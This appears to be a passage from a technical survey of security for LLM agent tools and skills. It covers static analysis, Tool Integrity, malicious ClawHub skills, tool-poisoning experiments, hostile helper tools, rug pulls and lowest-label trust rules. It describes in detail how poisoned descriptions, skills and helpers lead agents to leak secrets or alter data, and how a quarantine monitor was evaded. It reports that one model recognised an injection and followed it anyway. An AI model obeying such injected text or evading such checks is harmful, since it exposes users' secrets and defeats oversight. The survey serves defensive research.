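Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, combine an analysis of the tool's code with restrictions on each call. They demonstrate the method on the `write_file` tool, which they modified to also send its name and the length of the text to an outside metrics service. The tool's description doesn't mention this.

The tool's developer starts by running a static analysis, which examines the code without executing it and considers every path the program could take. The analyser looks for calls to library functions that affect the outside world, such as those that write a file or open a network connection, and produces a synopsis, a short list of what the tool can do with each input. For `write_file`, the synopsis shows that the path and the text can affect a file, and that the text can also affect what the tool sends over the network, which reveals the hidden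 reporting without anyone having to read the code.

Static analysis can't determine which file a call will change, because the model supplies the path later. On its own, it would have to treat `write_file` as able to overwrite any file. The developer therefore replaces the ordinary file-writing function with a sandboxed version, which takes the current call's limits as an extra argument and fails if the path is outside them. A further pass of the analysis checks that the developer has wrapped each effect in a sandbox and that no code can alter the limits before they reach it.

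When the agent's client program connects, the server sends it the synopsis. Before each call, a policy engine in the client compares the synopsis with the user's policy. Suppose the policy allows file changes in the workspace and forbids network traffic when the code is confidential. On an open-source project, the engine lets `write_file` run and sends the workspace limit with the call. If the code is confidential, the engine refuses the call because the reporting feature still has unrestricted network access.

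The client also needs to know that the server is running the program the developer analysed. Adam and colleagues say a complete system would need to check this with remote attestation, in which special hardware produces a signed statement of what code a machine has loaded.

The researchers tested a prototype on three coding tasks, each with a normal version and a faulty one. In the faulty versions, the model created a file for a secret key in the wrong directory, `write_file` reported on confidential code, or the agent published a project that contained a secret key. To compare protections fairly, they recorded each session and replayed it under four arrangements.

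| Protection | Normal tasks allowed | Faulty tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static analysis with a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox and the static analysis each blocked a legitimate change to a settings file. Only the combined method could allow that change and still stop the misplaced file, because it set limits separately for each call.

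Six cases that the researchers designed themselves show that the method can work, but not how often it would. The prototype received its policies from an "oracle", so the experiment didn't test whether a real system could work out what the user wanted. The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust, and Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms with Python and JavaScript, which many tool developers use. The analysis stops where a tool calls a shell command, a database or a web service. The prototype can limit which internet domains a tool contacts, but it can't let a tool read posts on a social network while preventing it from publishing one.

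A checker can avoid ever passing a dangerous tool only by rejecting some harmless ones, as the static analysis did in the experiment. Shi, Du and colleagues, in *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, a survey of agent security, give a proof for agents that also works for tools. For any program, one can build a tool that simulates it and deletes the user's files if the simulation ever finishes. A perfect checker could tell whether this tool is safe, and therefore whether the program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine that for every program.

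An alternative is to run a tool and observe it. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a system that plants recognisable data in a tool's files, settings and inputs, then checks whether the data appears in text that reaches the model. Finding it there is direct evidence of a leak, but a negative result covers only the calls tested, and the tool could behave differently on a particular date or for a particular customer.

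### Tool Integrity

In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a standard called Tool Integrity, which requires the system to confine every skill, plugin or script to its declared interface and documented behaviour. When the agent uses a component for its advertised purpose, the system must prevent hidden side effects such as reading unrelated files, contacting undisclosed network addresses, changing stored data outside the documented scope, or running commands that the task doesn't need. An image-generation skill that also copies the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines, violates the standard.

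Tool Integrity is a property of the system that runs the tool, so an honest developer isn't enough to ensure it. The system lacks Tool Integrity if nothing would stop the image skill from reading the key, even if the skill never reads it.

No defence that Qu and colleagues examined fully achieves this. Six designs for general agents don't address the problem because they assume that tools behave as documented. Five designs for the open-source assistant OpenClaw address it partly, through sandboxes, audits and monitoring. A sandbox can't stop a tool from misusing access it legitimately has. For example, a sandbox that lets a mail tool contact its mail server won't by itself stop the tool from sending a second, hidden message. Static analysis can miss deliberately obscured code.

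The standard also depends on the tool's documentation. Shi and colleagues found a tool described only as "Process some data", which is consistent with almost any behaviour. A tool whose long description disclosed that it keeps a copy of everything it receives would satisfy Tool Integrity but still be a bad choice for the salary spreadsheet. A platform therefore needs to require specific descriptions and decide which documented behaviour it will accept.

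Tool Integrity also does not cover what a tool returns. The mail reader still satisfies it when delivering a stranger's instructions, because delivering messages is its documented function. Qu and colleagues address that danger with separate requirements, including one that every action the agent takes must trace back to a user instruction.

### What origin alone can support

A digital signature is computed from the exact contents of a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The check doesn't cover what the code does. If the developer of the PDF converter signed the version that uploads files and another version that doesn't, both signatures would be valid. A signature made with a stolen key would also be valid.

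Few MCP servers have even this much evidence. Of 74,101 servers, Schipper found 5,143 published through the main package collections for JavaScript and Python, and 2,122 of those had a build attestation, a signed record that links a package to how it was built. Another 18,946 servers appeared in the official registry, which Schipper classifies as a third-party report, not independent confirmation. *A First Look* found that weak ownership checks at registries let hijacked servers through.

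Users of a remote server never receive a package whose signature they could check. According to Afsar, almost half of the 24,135 servers in the official registry were available only remotely in August 2026. A secure web connection can confirm that the user has reached the right domain, but not which code is running there.

Knowing a tool's origin is still useful. It protects users from impostors, gives a platform someone to contact about a fault, and lets the platform withdraw all of one publisher's tools together. It also connects a tool to its publisher's record. In the survey by Shi and colleagues, 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches between description and code, partly because servers with many tools have more chances for a mismatch. But within servers that had several mismatches, two-thirds were of that server's most common type. Shi and colleagues think this repetition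 may come from shared habits and templates. One mismatch is therefore a reason to check the publisher's other tools.

A tool's origin justifies much more trust when the publisher and the user belong to the same organisation. A company can read the code of its own payroll server, test it, and decide when it changes, so it can check whether the server's annotations are true. A signature on a stranger's `summarize` tool would identify whom to hold responsible if the salaries leaked, but the user would need other evidence to judge whether they will.

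## Tools added at runtime, and what a hostile one can do

The user in the salary task registered `summarize` that morning, so nobody had time to gather such evidence. When a tool is added at runtime, the platform has to classify it mostly from the developer's own definition, which the tool's server sends at that moment.

*Les Dissonances*, a 2026 study by Li, Cui and colleagues of agents that draw on many tools at once, describes toolkits that create their tools when the agent starts. The installed package contains one generic tool, and a remote server can supply the names and descriptions of the actual tools later, so an auditor who reads the package sees only the generic tool.

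A hostile tool can do harm at several stages. Its description enters the model's context when the agent lists its available tools. The tool can request data the job doesn't need through its arguments, and its results can mislead the model. The developer can change the tool after someone approves it. A skill can also harm the user directly, before the agent calls anything.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

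ClawHub is the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* reports that the security company Koi discovered a coordinated attack there on 1 February 2026. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) is a first-person account by an OpenClaw agent that helped with the audit, but the researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. The audit covered all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 apparently came from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

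The ClawHavoc skills mostly targeted the user, not the model. Their documentation looked professional and had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install a helper program first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't scan. On a Mac, the user had to paste in a command, which installed malware that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Many skills offered popular functions such as tracking wallets or summarising YouTube videos, and some had names one typo away from that of ClawHub's own command-line program.

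The other six skills worked differently. Two contained what looked like working code for searching a prediction market, but one line in the middle gave the attacker a remote command line on the user's machine. That line ran during ordinary searches, so the skills could have passed a test of whether the search worked. Another skill posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, including its credentials, to an outside address.

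By 16 February, Koi, which sells protection against such attacks, had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen from 12% to about 8% because the marketplace had grown even faster. Other counts differ. Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* gives a higher total than Koi's and links the skills to only 12 accounts, one of which uploaded 677 of them.

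VPN Central also reports that anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub, so the marketplace had little evidence of who the publishers were.

### Instructions in a tool's description

Security researchers call a prompt injection in a tool's description "tool poisoning". *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tests how often it works and whether the software around the model helps prevent it. The researchers connected each agent to two servers. One provided five legitimate tools for handling files and making web requests, and the other provided tools with poisoned definitions. They also planted a secret in the agent's workspace. The user asked for something harmless, while the poisoned text was written to make the agent send the secret to a web address they monitored.

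They ran 45 such scenarios with 18 models and 12 frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents. The 12 include OpenAI's programming interface used without a framework. Of the combinations that produced a verdict, 22.9% were vulnerable.

A combination counted as vulnerable if, for example, the agent made a call that included the attacker's address, whether or not any secret was stolen. The researchers confirmed that the secret itself arrived in 255 of the 2,113 vulnerable cases, or 12%. About half of the vulnerable cases were calls to tools on the malicious server, which only recorded the calls in the test. In a real attack, the attacker would already have whatever those calls contained.

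The choice of model made by far the largest difference. Claude Fable 5 was vulnerable in 0.4% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5%, compared with 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Newer models weren't always safer. Mistral Large 3 was vulnerable in 43.7% of cases, about twice the rate of Mistral Large 2. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those cases it identified the text as a prompt injection and followed it anyway. The scenarios came from published techniques, so a low rate may partly reflect what was in a model's training data.

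None of the frameworks checked the tool descriptions. Nine had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, and some scenarios reused a legitimate tool's name. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call. Neither framework's designers had intended this behaviour as a defence against poisoning.

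Shaikh and Montaruli also built a simple scanner that flags instructions, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers. Six of the nine mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as telling the model to use a newer version. The scanner missed poisoned text that was phrased like a company policy or written in another language, and it couldn't catch instructions that arrived in a tool's results.

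The study's "dynamic registration" category had a success rate of 3.8%. The description in that scenario only mentioned dynamic registration, so the figure isn't evidence about tools that are actually added mid-session.

The researchers reported their findings to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass on definitions unchanged. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. Trusting a server is reasonable when a company runs it itself, but when a user has just added the server, this assumes what a trust class is supposed to establish.

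### The same text as a skill and as a prompt

A skill's instructions influence an agent more than a tool's description does, because the agent loads them in order to follow them. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what a malicious skill author could do with that influence in 11 open-source agents, including OpenClaw.

The TrustProbe system first searches the agent's source code for paths from the text of a skill to a sensitive operation, such as running a command, changing a file or contacting a server. It found 1,566 such paths. For each one, a language model writes a plausible skill containing a unique marker. TrustProbe installs the skill, runs the agent in a fresh session and records which operations take place. If the marker doesn't reach the sensitive operation, the model revises the skill and tries again.

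The researchers counted a path as a vulnerability only if the marker reached the sensitive operation and they could see actual harm, such as a file's contents appearing in the conversation. They found 104 vulnerabilities. The skill's author could run commands in 49 of them, read files in 27, and change files in 22. The other six involved network requests or running code.

Wang and colleagues argue that a user's request to follow a skill's instructions does not by itself justify letting the skill's text reach a sensitive operation, even when that is the user's whole request, as in their example. The text should reach such an operation only if the agent has validated it for that operation, the user has agreed to that kind of use, or the component that enforces permissions can still tell where the text came from. None of these conditions was met in any of the 104 vulnerabilities. However, the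 agents all used the same model and were running with their most permissive settings, almost always without a sandbox.

Next, the researchers pasted the body of each malicious skill into an ordinary user message. Only 33 of the 104 attacks still worked. In OpenClaw the number fell from 24 to 1, and in Pochi, a coding agent, from 13 to 9. When an attack failed, the agent had usually taken a different route through the task or called the operation with different arguments, rather than refusing.

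Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how frameworks present skills. OpenClaw's system prompt, for example, lists the installed skills and instructs the model to read the matching one and follow it, while a user's message comes with no such instruction.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. All 104 attacks had already worked once as skills, and agents' behavior varies between runs, so a few would likely have failed if rerun as skills. But this can't easily explain a fall from 24 to 1.

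Eight of the agents let users configure approvals, and these agents accounted for 89 of the vulnerabilities. Stricter settings helped, but 31 of the 89 could still be exploited under the strictest usable settings. Some operations never went through the approval check, and the approval policy didn't cover others.

The study's most important finding for trust classes concerns provenance. Once a skill is loaded, none of the 11 agents can distinguish an argument that came from the skill from one that came from the user. Three agents do take account of skills when they decide what needs approval, and all three use this to grant permission:

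| Agent | How a skill affects approval |
|---|---|
| Qwen Code | The skill's author can list tools for the agent to approve automatically |
| OpenClaw | A setting automatically trusts programs that come with an installed skill |
| Pochi | The agent treats loading a skill as read-only and approves it without asking |

A platform would normally want a tool from an unknown source to have fewer permissions than the user, but in Qwen Code an unknown author can write the permissions into the skill. Two agents scan skills at installation, but OpenClaw's scanner skips `SKILL.md`, the file that contains a skill's instructions.

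The researchers also ran 633 real skills from public collections. In about a quarter of the 2,963 runs, content from the skill travelled along one of the vulnerable paths. A useful skill often has to supply a command or a file name, so this doesn't make those skills malicious. But small edits turned 15 of them into working attacks, so an attacker who took over a popular skill would have little to change.

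### Helpers that take or alter data

Poisoned descriptions and malicious skills contain instructions that a careful reader could recognise as out of place. Li and colleagues studied hostile tools disguised as useful helpers for other tools, an attack they call cross-tool harvesting and polluting (XTHP).

In one experiment, an agent had a tool that finds financial news about a company using its stock ticker, such as AAPL, rather than its name. The researchers added a second tool whose description offered to convert names into tickers. The agent used it before the news tool, even though the model already knew the tickers. The description suited the task and contained no suspicious command.

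Once the agent calls the helper, the helper's developer can collect data through the arguments. The researchers' example is a tool that supposedly checks a location the user has typed in, but also requests the user's current address for comparison. The request can appear in the tool's description, an argument's description, or just the argument's name. If the address is anywhere in the conversation, the agent tends to supply it. In the salary task, `summarize` might have an argument for the intended readers, and the agent would then send the tool's developer the distribution list along with the spreadsheet.

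The helper can also alter what other tools receive or return. One that runs before a video search could replace a neutral query about a political candidate with a search for a scandal. One that runs after a financial tool, supposedly to validate the data, could return share prices that are 10% too high. In one of the researchers' own runs, a request for Netflix's share price ended up with Nike's ticker. A filter that searches results for prompt injections would miss these results because they contain no instructions and look like ordinary data.

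To measure how widely this works, Li and colleagues built an automatic tester called Chord. For each target tool, a language model writes two hostile helpers, one to run before the target and one to run after it. Chord gives an agent five tasks for each helper and checks whether the agent calls the helper. It then runs further rounds to test whether the helper can take or alter data. The researchers collected 281 tools from the public repositories of LangChain and LlamaIndex, and tested the 66 they could set up without a paid account or a complicated environment.

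| Outcome | Tools affected, out of 66 |
|---|---|
| The agent called the hostile helper | 50 |
| The helper obtained data from the task | 48 |
| The helper altered the target's input or results | 45 |

A tool counted as affected if the attack worked in at least one of five rounds. This threshold is low, but many of the attacks were reliable. Among the tools for which the helper was called at least once, the median success rate was 100% when the helper ran before the target.

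The table shows how many ordinary tools a hostile helper can attach itself to. The 66 tools weren't hostile themselves, and reviewing them more thoroughly wouldn't reduce the number much, because the weakness is in how the agent chooses what else to call.

Existing defences made little difference. In a sample of ten tools, agents called the helper that ran first 78% of the time without a defence, and 60% to 77% of the time with one, depending on which of four defences was used. The helper obtained data in 49% of attempts without a defence and in 50% to 59% with a defence. With so few tools, differences of this size may be due to chance. Li and colleagues explain that the defences look for text or behaviour that doesn't fit the task, but these helpers do fit it.

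More capable models were also easier to exploit. The helper that ran first succeeded 75% of the time with GPT-4o, 58% with GPT-OSS 120B and 26% with Llama 4 Scout, which often failed to recognize that one tool was meant to prepare the input for another. The strongest recent models, however, resisted best in the tests of poisoned descriptions. Li and colleagues didn't test those models, so it's unclear whether a model that refuses a suspicious instruction will also turn down a tool that seems helpful.

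### A tool that behaves well during a trial

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, studied malicious tools that would seem safe if an agent or user tried them out on harmless requests before trusting them with anything important. Their benchmark, TRUST-Bench, has 1,970 episodes in which a tool may contain a hidden trigger. One web search tool, for example, turns harmful only if the final call exports the results with cross-checking and citations switched off, and meets one further condition. Each malicious case has a matching safe one with the same task and interface.

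In each episode, the agent makes three trial calls. It gets a normal response, checks whether identifiers and checksums are consistent, and runs a test in a sandbox. The agent then proposes a final call, which a defence must allow or reject.

Yan and colleagues propose a defence called VISTA-Guard. It counts the irregularities in the trial calls, such as warnings and mismatched identifiers, and combines them with a summary of the final call's parameters. A fine-tuned language model uses both to estimate the risk. The researchers score each defence by a formula that penalises dangerous calls it lets through more heavily than harmless calls it blocks:

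score = 100 − 2 × (% of malicious calls accepted) − 1.5 × (% of normal calls rejected)

Negative scores count as zero.

| Defence | Malicious calls accepted | Normal calls rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard, best model | 4.2% | 5.0% | 84.2 |
| VISTA-Guard, unfamiliar tools | 2.4% | 25.5% | 56.9 |
| Word-frequency classifier with the same input | 9.1% | 17.7% | 55.2 |
| Word-frequency classifier, unfamiliar tools | 1.6% | 31.0% | 50.3 |
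| GPT-5.4 as a judge | 22.2% | 80.4% | 0 |

VISTA-Guard's score fell from 84.2 to 56.9 on unfamiliar tools because it blocked a quarter of the normal calls. It let through a smaller share of malicious calls than it did on familiar tools. For tools a user has just added, which are almost always unfamiliar, the main problem would therefore be interruptions to legitimate work. The simple classifier came close to VISTA-Guard on unfamiliar tools, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from simply having a record of the trial.

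That record is useful only if the hostile tool leaves traces in it. In one example from the paper, both consistency checks found that a checksum had changed. If a developer made a hostile tool behave perfectly in all three trial calls, the defence would have little to judge beyond the parameters of the final call. When the researchers gave one version of VISTA-Guard only those parameters, it rejected 89% of normal calls. Yan and colleagues say they have not yet studied attackers who adapt to the defence.

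### Tools that web pages register

WebMCP is a draft web standard that lets a page offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. For example, a shop could register a checkout tool so the agent doesn't have to find and click the right buttons. Nobody reviews such a tool beforehand, and it may exist only while the page is open.

Browsers separate websites by origin, which is roughly the site's address. But when a shop loads an advertising or analytics script from another company, the script runs with the shop's origin. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that under the draft standard, a hostile script loaded this way can remove the shop's checkout tool or replace it with its own.

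The proposed defence, also called WebMCP-Phalanx, has the browser issue a capability, in Hardy's sense, whenever a script registers a tool. Only a script that holds the capability can change or remove that tool. In tests, this reduced successful attempts to replace or remove the site's tools from 20 out of 20 to none. The browser then assigns each tool to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Condition | Treatment |
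|---|---|---|
| Green | The tool has a valid capability and behaves as declared | The agent can use it directly |
| Yellow | The tool has a valid capability, but its declaration includes making changes | A model briefly checks its content |
| Red | The tool has no valid capability, or it has broken its declaration | The system quarantines or blocks it, and may ask the user |

The origin check is supposed to put an attacker's tool in the red tier, but it can't when the attacker's script is on the same site, because every script that registers a tool receives a valid capability for it. The capability proves that whoever controls the tool now also registered it, but not whether that was the shop or its advertiser.

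In tests, 69 of 80 attacks through tool descriptions succeeded without any defence, and 71 succeeded with the labels alone. Lee and colleagues suggest that the labels gave the agent false reassurance, although a difference of two could also be chance. For the check to work, the browser would have to identify which script registered a tool, and the site's operator would have to declare which scripts to trust. The browser can't infer which scripts the operator trusts, because a site also loads scripts that its operator doesn't want handling payments.

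The second part of the defence, a separate model that can't call tools, did much better. It reads descriptions and results before they reach the main agent. With this quarantine model in place, none of the 80 attacks through descriptions succeeded, and only two of the 80 attacks through results did. In those two, the agent called a malicious tool because of its name, before the inspection had finished. The agent completed 56 out of 80 tasks, compared with 61 in the tests without an attack, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

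An attacker who knew the quarantine model's instructions and received feedback on each attempt bypassed the inspection for 15 of 16 malicious descriptions, usually after a single rewrite. The attacker made the tool's name more persuasive and kept the description innocent. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend including tool names in the inspection and holding back every call until it is complete.

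Removing a tool doesn't remove what it has already returned. In one test, a tool on the first page returned instructions for a bank transfer, and the user then moved to another page. Clearing the tool at that point reduced the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the text was still in the conversation. When the system also stopped trusting the tool's earlier results, the rate fell to zero. These figures come from a version that ran as a script on the page. A browser maker could protect the registry better, but would still need information from the site about whom it trusts.

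### Changes after approval

A developer can offer a harmless tool, wait until people have approved it, and then make it harmful. Security researchers call this a rug pull. *ChainWatch* (2026) points out that an MCP client has no built-in way to detect that a server has changed a tool's definition. More than the description can change. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, includes new code behind the same interface, a server address that now leads somewhere else, a compromised software component the tool relies on, and a series of small changes that each look harmless.

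The simplest protection is to pin the tool's definition. When someone approves a tool, the client stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's description and arguments. Each time it lists the tool again, it computes a new hash, and if the two differ, it warns the user or refuses to load the tool. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend this, and found that none of the 12 frameworks compared definitions between listings.

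The maintainers of MCP's software development kit rejected a report about rug pulls, saying that the host should review tool calls and not rely on a notice that the attacker controls. This is a good argument against depending on the server to announce its own changes, but it doesn't apply to a hash, which the client computes itself.

Pinning protects only what the client has hashed, so a developer can still change the code behind a tool's definition, as with ChatGPT's snapshots. A user could also pin the code of a locally installed tool, but not code on a remote server. Pinning also doesn't protect against tools that were already hostile when the user first approved them, such as the ClawHavoc skills.

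Signed definitions let a client check whether a change came from the original publisher. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one proposal, built on OAuth, that is meant to stop both impostors and rug pulls. If an intruder takes over a server but doesn't have the publisher's key, the client can reject the intruder's definitions. But a dishonest publisher can still sign a malicious new version. Signing is therefore most useful alongside pinning, since it lets a client treat an update from a known publisher differently from a change by someone else.

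Renewed approval adds a person's judgement, as when a workspace administrator reviews a changed tool in ChatGPT. But the administrator can judge only what the server discloses. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes a tool that passes checks on its metadata and declared interface but turns harmful later, when only the host running it could notice. A developer can also wear reviewers down with many small changes until they approve each one without much thought.

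| Defence | Stage it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning descriptions | When the agent lists the tool | Plausible offers of help; instructions in results |
| Pinned hash | Changes to the definition | A tool that was hostile from the start; new code behind the same definition |
| Signed definition | Impostors, and changes by anyone without the key | A dishonest publisher; a stolen key |
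| Renewed approval | Changes that the reviewer can see | Changes in the server's behaviour; gradual changes |
| Quarantine model | Descriptions and results | Persuasive names; false data that looks normal |
| Trial calls with a risk score | Tools that turn harmful later | Tools that leave no traces during the trial |

Passing arguments to the tool remains the least protected stage. A scanner or a quarantine model might flag an argument the tool doesn't need, such as a home address for a currency converter. But `summarize` needs the spreadsheet, so if a hostile version passed every check, its developer would have the salaries after the first call.

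## The rule that a chain has the lowest trust of its parts

A platform often can't rule out that a tool like `summarize` is hostile, but it still has to decide what an agent may do in a session that uses it. A natural cautious answer is to trust a chain no more than its least trusted part. This can mean two rules, because the "parts" can be either the tools the agent calls or the data that influences its actions.

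### Classes of tools and labels of values

Under the lowest-class rule, a chain gets the lowest trust class among the tools it calls:

class(chain) = min(class(t₁), …, class(tₙ))

In the salary task, that is the user-registered class, because of `summarize`.

The lowest-label rule applies to values, meaning pieces of data such as a web page, a summary or an argument to a call. Each value has a trust label, and a value that depends on others gets the lowest label among everything that influenced it. An action such as sending an email gets its label in the same way:

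label(v) = min(source(v), label(u₁), …, label(uₖ))

Here source(v) is the label of v's immediate source, and u₁ to uₖ are the values that directly influenced v. The spreadsheet might have a high label and the web page a low one, since strangers wrote the page. The summary draws on both, so it gets the low label, and so does the email.

The rules give the same result for the salary task but different results after small changes to it. Suppose the company builds its own versions of `fetch_url` and `summarize`. All four tools are then in the highest class, but the email still has a low label because strangers write the page. Or suppose a script calls an unreviewed currency converter, discards the result, and emails the spreadsheet to the payroll office. The converter puts the whole chain in the user-registered class, but the email keeps its high label because nothing from the converter influenced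 it.

The lowest-class rule can replace the lowest-label rule only if no tool returns anything less trustworthy than itself. A mail reader breaks this condition whenever it returns a stranger's message.

### Integrity levels on military computers

The lowest-label rule goes back to the Biba integrity model of 1977, which was meant for military computers. The model addresses cases such as a vital logistics program that relies on a shared subroutine to find the best route. Many people need to run the subroutine, but a less trusted user who can alter it can sabotage the logistics program without changing the program itself.

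The model gives every program and every file an integrity level. Of its several alternative policies for using these levels, the low-water mark policy is the closest to the lowest-label rule. When a program reads a file with a lower level than its own, the program drops to the file's level. From then on, it may write only to files, and start only programs, at or below its new level. Information from a file can therefore never reach a file with a higher level, no matter how many programs pass it along.

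An agent's session can be treated like one of these programs. Once the agent reads the web page, the session drops to the page's level and can't change anything more trusted. But the level never rises again, so a program that reads the wrong file can lock itself out of files it needs until it is restarted.

The better-known strict integrity policy forbids a program from reading any lower-level file. This avoids the lockout, but the agent could never open the web page. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything, and the system controls only what the program writes and which programs it starts. Each program then has to check whether what it reads is sound, which is difficult for a language model that receives web pages and user requests in the same form.

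### Why the minimum and not some other combination

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) presented a general theory of how to label combined data a year before the Biba model. The theory starts with a finite set of classes and a relation that specifies which flows from one class to another are allowed. When a program combines values from two classes, the result belongs to a combined class.

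Denning's examples concern secrecy, where a result must be at least as secret as each of its inputs. The direction reverses for integrity, where data may flow only to places that are equally or less trusted, so combining data from two classes gives a result in the lower class.

One half of Denning's argument for the combined class, translated into trust labels, shows that the result can't have a higher label than either input. A program that adds *a* to *b* produces a copy of *a* when *b* is zero. If the sum could have a higher label than *a*, anyone could make an untrusted number trusted by adding a trusted zero to it.

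The other half shows that the label doesn't need to be lower than both inputs. If the rules allow both *a* and *b* to flow to some place, a program can copy them there and combine them, so forbidding the combined value from flowing there would achieve nothing. A value computed from reviewed values is therefore still reviewed, whether it has two inputs or fifty. This is reasonable for labels, but it fails when trust means a probability.

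Denning also shows that a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is secure. This is because permitted flows are transitive, meaning that if data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may flow from A to C. A monitor can therefore check an agent's calls one at a time, without knowing how the chain will end.

The theory also covers classes that can't all be ranked in a single line from low to high. When neither of two classes is lower than the other, their combination gets the highest class below both. *Modelling Trust and Trusted Systems* (Oliver and Kuure, 2026) gives an example from remote attestation. At one level, a machine has proved its identity but supplied no measurement of its software. At another, the measurement is correct but unsigned. Neither level is higher than the other, and the only level below both is total failure.

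A platform that ranks tools would have trouble comparing an untested tool from a verified publisher with a well-tested tool from an anonymous one. If it puts them in a single order, it has to decide that one kind of evidence always matters more. If it leaves them unranked, a chain that uses both may end up in a class lower than either.

### MinTrust in the Agentic Reference Monitor

Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, applies the lowest-label rule to language-model agents. The paper describes the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), a program that sits between an agent and its tools and allows or denies each call. ARM uses five trust levels, from highest to lowest:

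| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| SysInstr | The operator's system instructions |
| UserInput | The user's messages |
| ToolTrusted | Trusted tool output, such as a signed response from a web service |
| ToolUntrusted | Untrusted tool output, such as the raw text of a web page |
| ToolDesc | Tool descriptions, which a hostile server can manipulate |

As the agent works, ARM builds a graph of its calls and the data they return. An arrow runs from each call to its result, and from each piece of data to any later call that uses it as input. The ancestors of an item are everything that leads to it along these arrows. ARM then computes:

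MinTrust(v) = the minimum of τ(u) over all data items u among v's ancestors

where τ(u) is the level ARM gave the data when it arrived. By default, ARM denies a call if its MinTrust is below ToolTrusted.

In Chinaei's example, an agent calls `read_emails` and gets a message from a stranger who asks for a $50,000 transfer. It passes the message to `format_response`, which rewrites it as a summary, and then tries to send the summary to the finance department with `send_email`. A simpler monitor that checks only whether the text appeared in an earlier tool result would allow the email, because `format_response` returned that text. ARM traces the summary back to the stranger's message, finds a MinTrust of ToolUntrusted, and denies the call.

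Chinaei states the threshold as a check on every call. That check would have stopped the agent one step earlier, because `format_response` also took the untrusted message as input. In the salary task, it would have kept the agent from summarising the web page. The example makes more sense if the threshold applies only to sinks such as `send_email`, which is also where Chinaei defines a security violation. Even then, ARM would block the salary summary email when the page is harmless and the user asked for exactly this email, unless a trusted check had raised the page's label.

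ARM can reduce such refusals by labeling each field of a structured result separately. A contact's name can then be trusted while the address beside it, which an outsider supplied, is not. The agent may use the name in a message but may not send anything to the address. This helps only if whoever sets up ARM labels the fields individually, because otherwise each field gets the label of the whole record.

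### A proof by induction

The lowest-label rule guarantees that nothing with a low label has influenced an action with a high label. The proof starts with a list of every value and action in the session, in order of appearance. Each version of a file counts as a new value, so influence always runs from earlier items to later ones. An item's source label is the label its own source gives it, before the rule accounts for other influences.

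The claim is that if an item's label is at least *h*, then everything that influenced it, directly or through other items, has a source label of at least *h*.

The claim is true for the first item in the list because nothing came before it to influence it.

Now suppose the claim is true for every item before some item *x*, and that *x* has a label of at least *h*. The label of *x* is the minimum of its source label and the labels of its direct influences, so its source label and the label of each direct influence *u* must also be at least *h*.

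Any influence on *x* is either one of these direct influences or something that influenced one of them. Each direct influence *u* has a source label of at least *h*, because an item's label is never higher than its source label. Anything that influenced *u* also has a source label of at least *h*, because *u* has a label of at least *h* and comes before *x*, so the claim already holds for *u*. This proves the claim for *x*, and repeating the argument for each item in order proves it for the whole list.

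The rule is therefore sound in the sense that a platform that allows a sink only when its label is at least *h* will never allow one with a lower-labelled influence, however long the chain is. Chinaei gives a shorter proof of a similar result for the graph. A later item's ancestors include all the ancestors of any item that leads to it, and adding members to a set can't raise its minimum.

### From the proof to a safe chain

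The proof is about labels in a record. The conclusion that a real chain is safe needs three premises about the world:

1. Correct labels: each source label is accurate when the platform assigns it and stays accurate for as long as the platform relies on it.
2. Complete records: the platform records everything that influences an action.
3. Influence only: the chain is safe as long as nothing below the required level influenced its actions.

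With these premises, any sink the platform allows is safe.

If a label is wrong at the start, the rule passes the mistake down the chain. Suppose a platform labels the output of `fetch_url` as trusted because the company has reviewed the tool. A stranger's instructions on a fetched page will then reach `send_email` with a high label, even though every minimum is computed correctly. Chinaei acknowledges that ARM is only as good as the labels on tool outputs. A label can also become wrong later, for example when a developer changes the code behind an approved tool.

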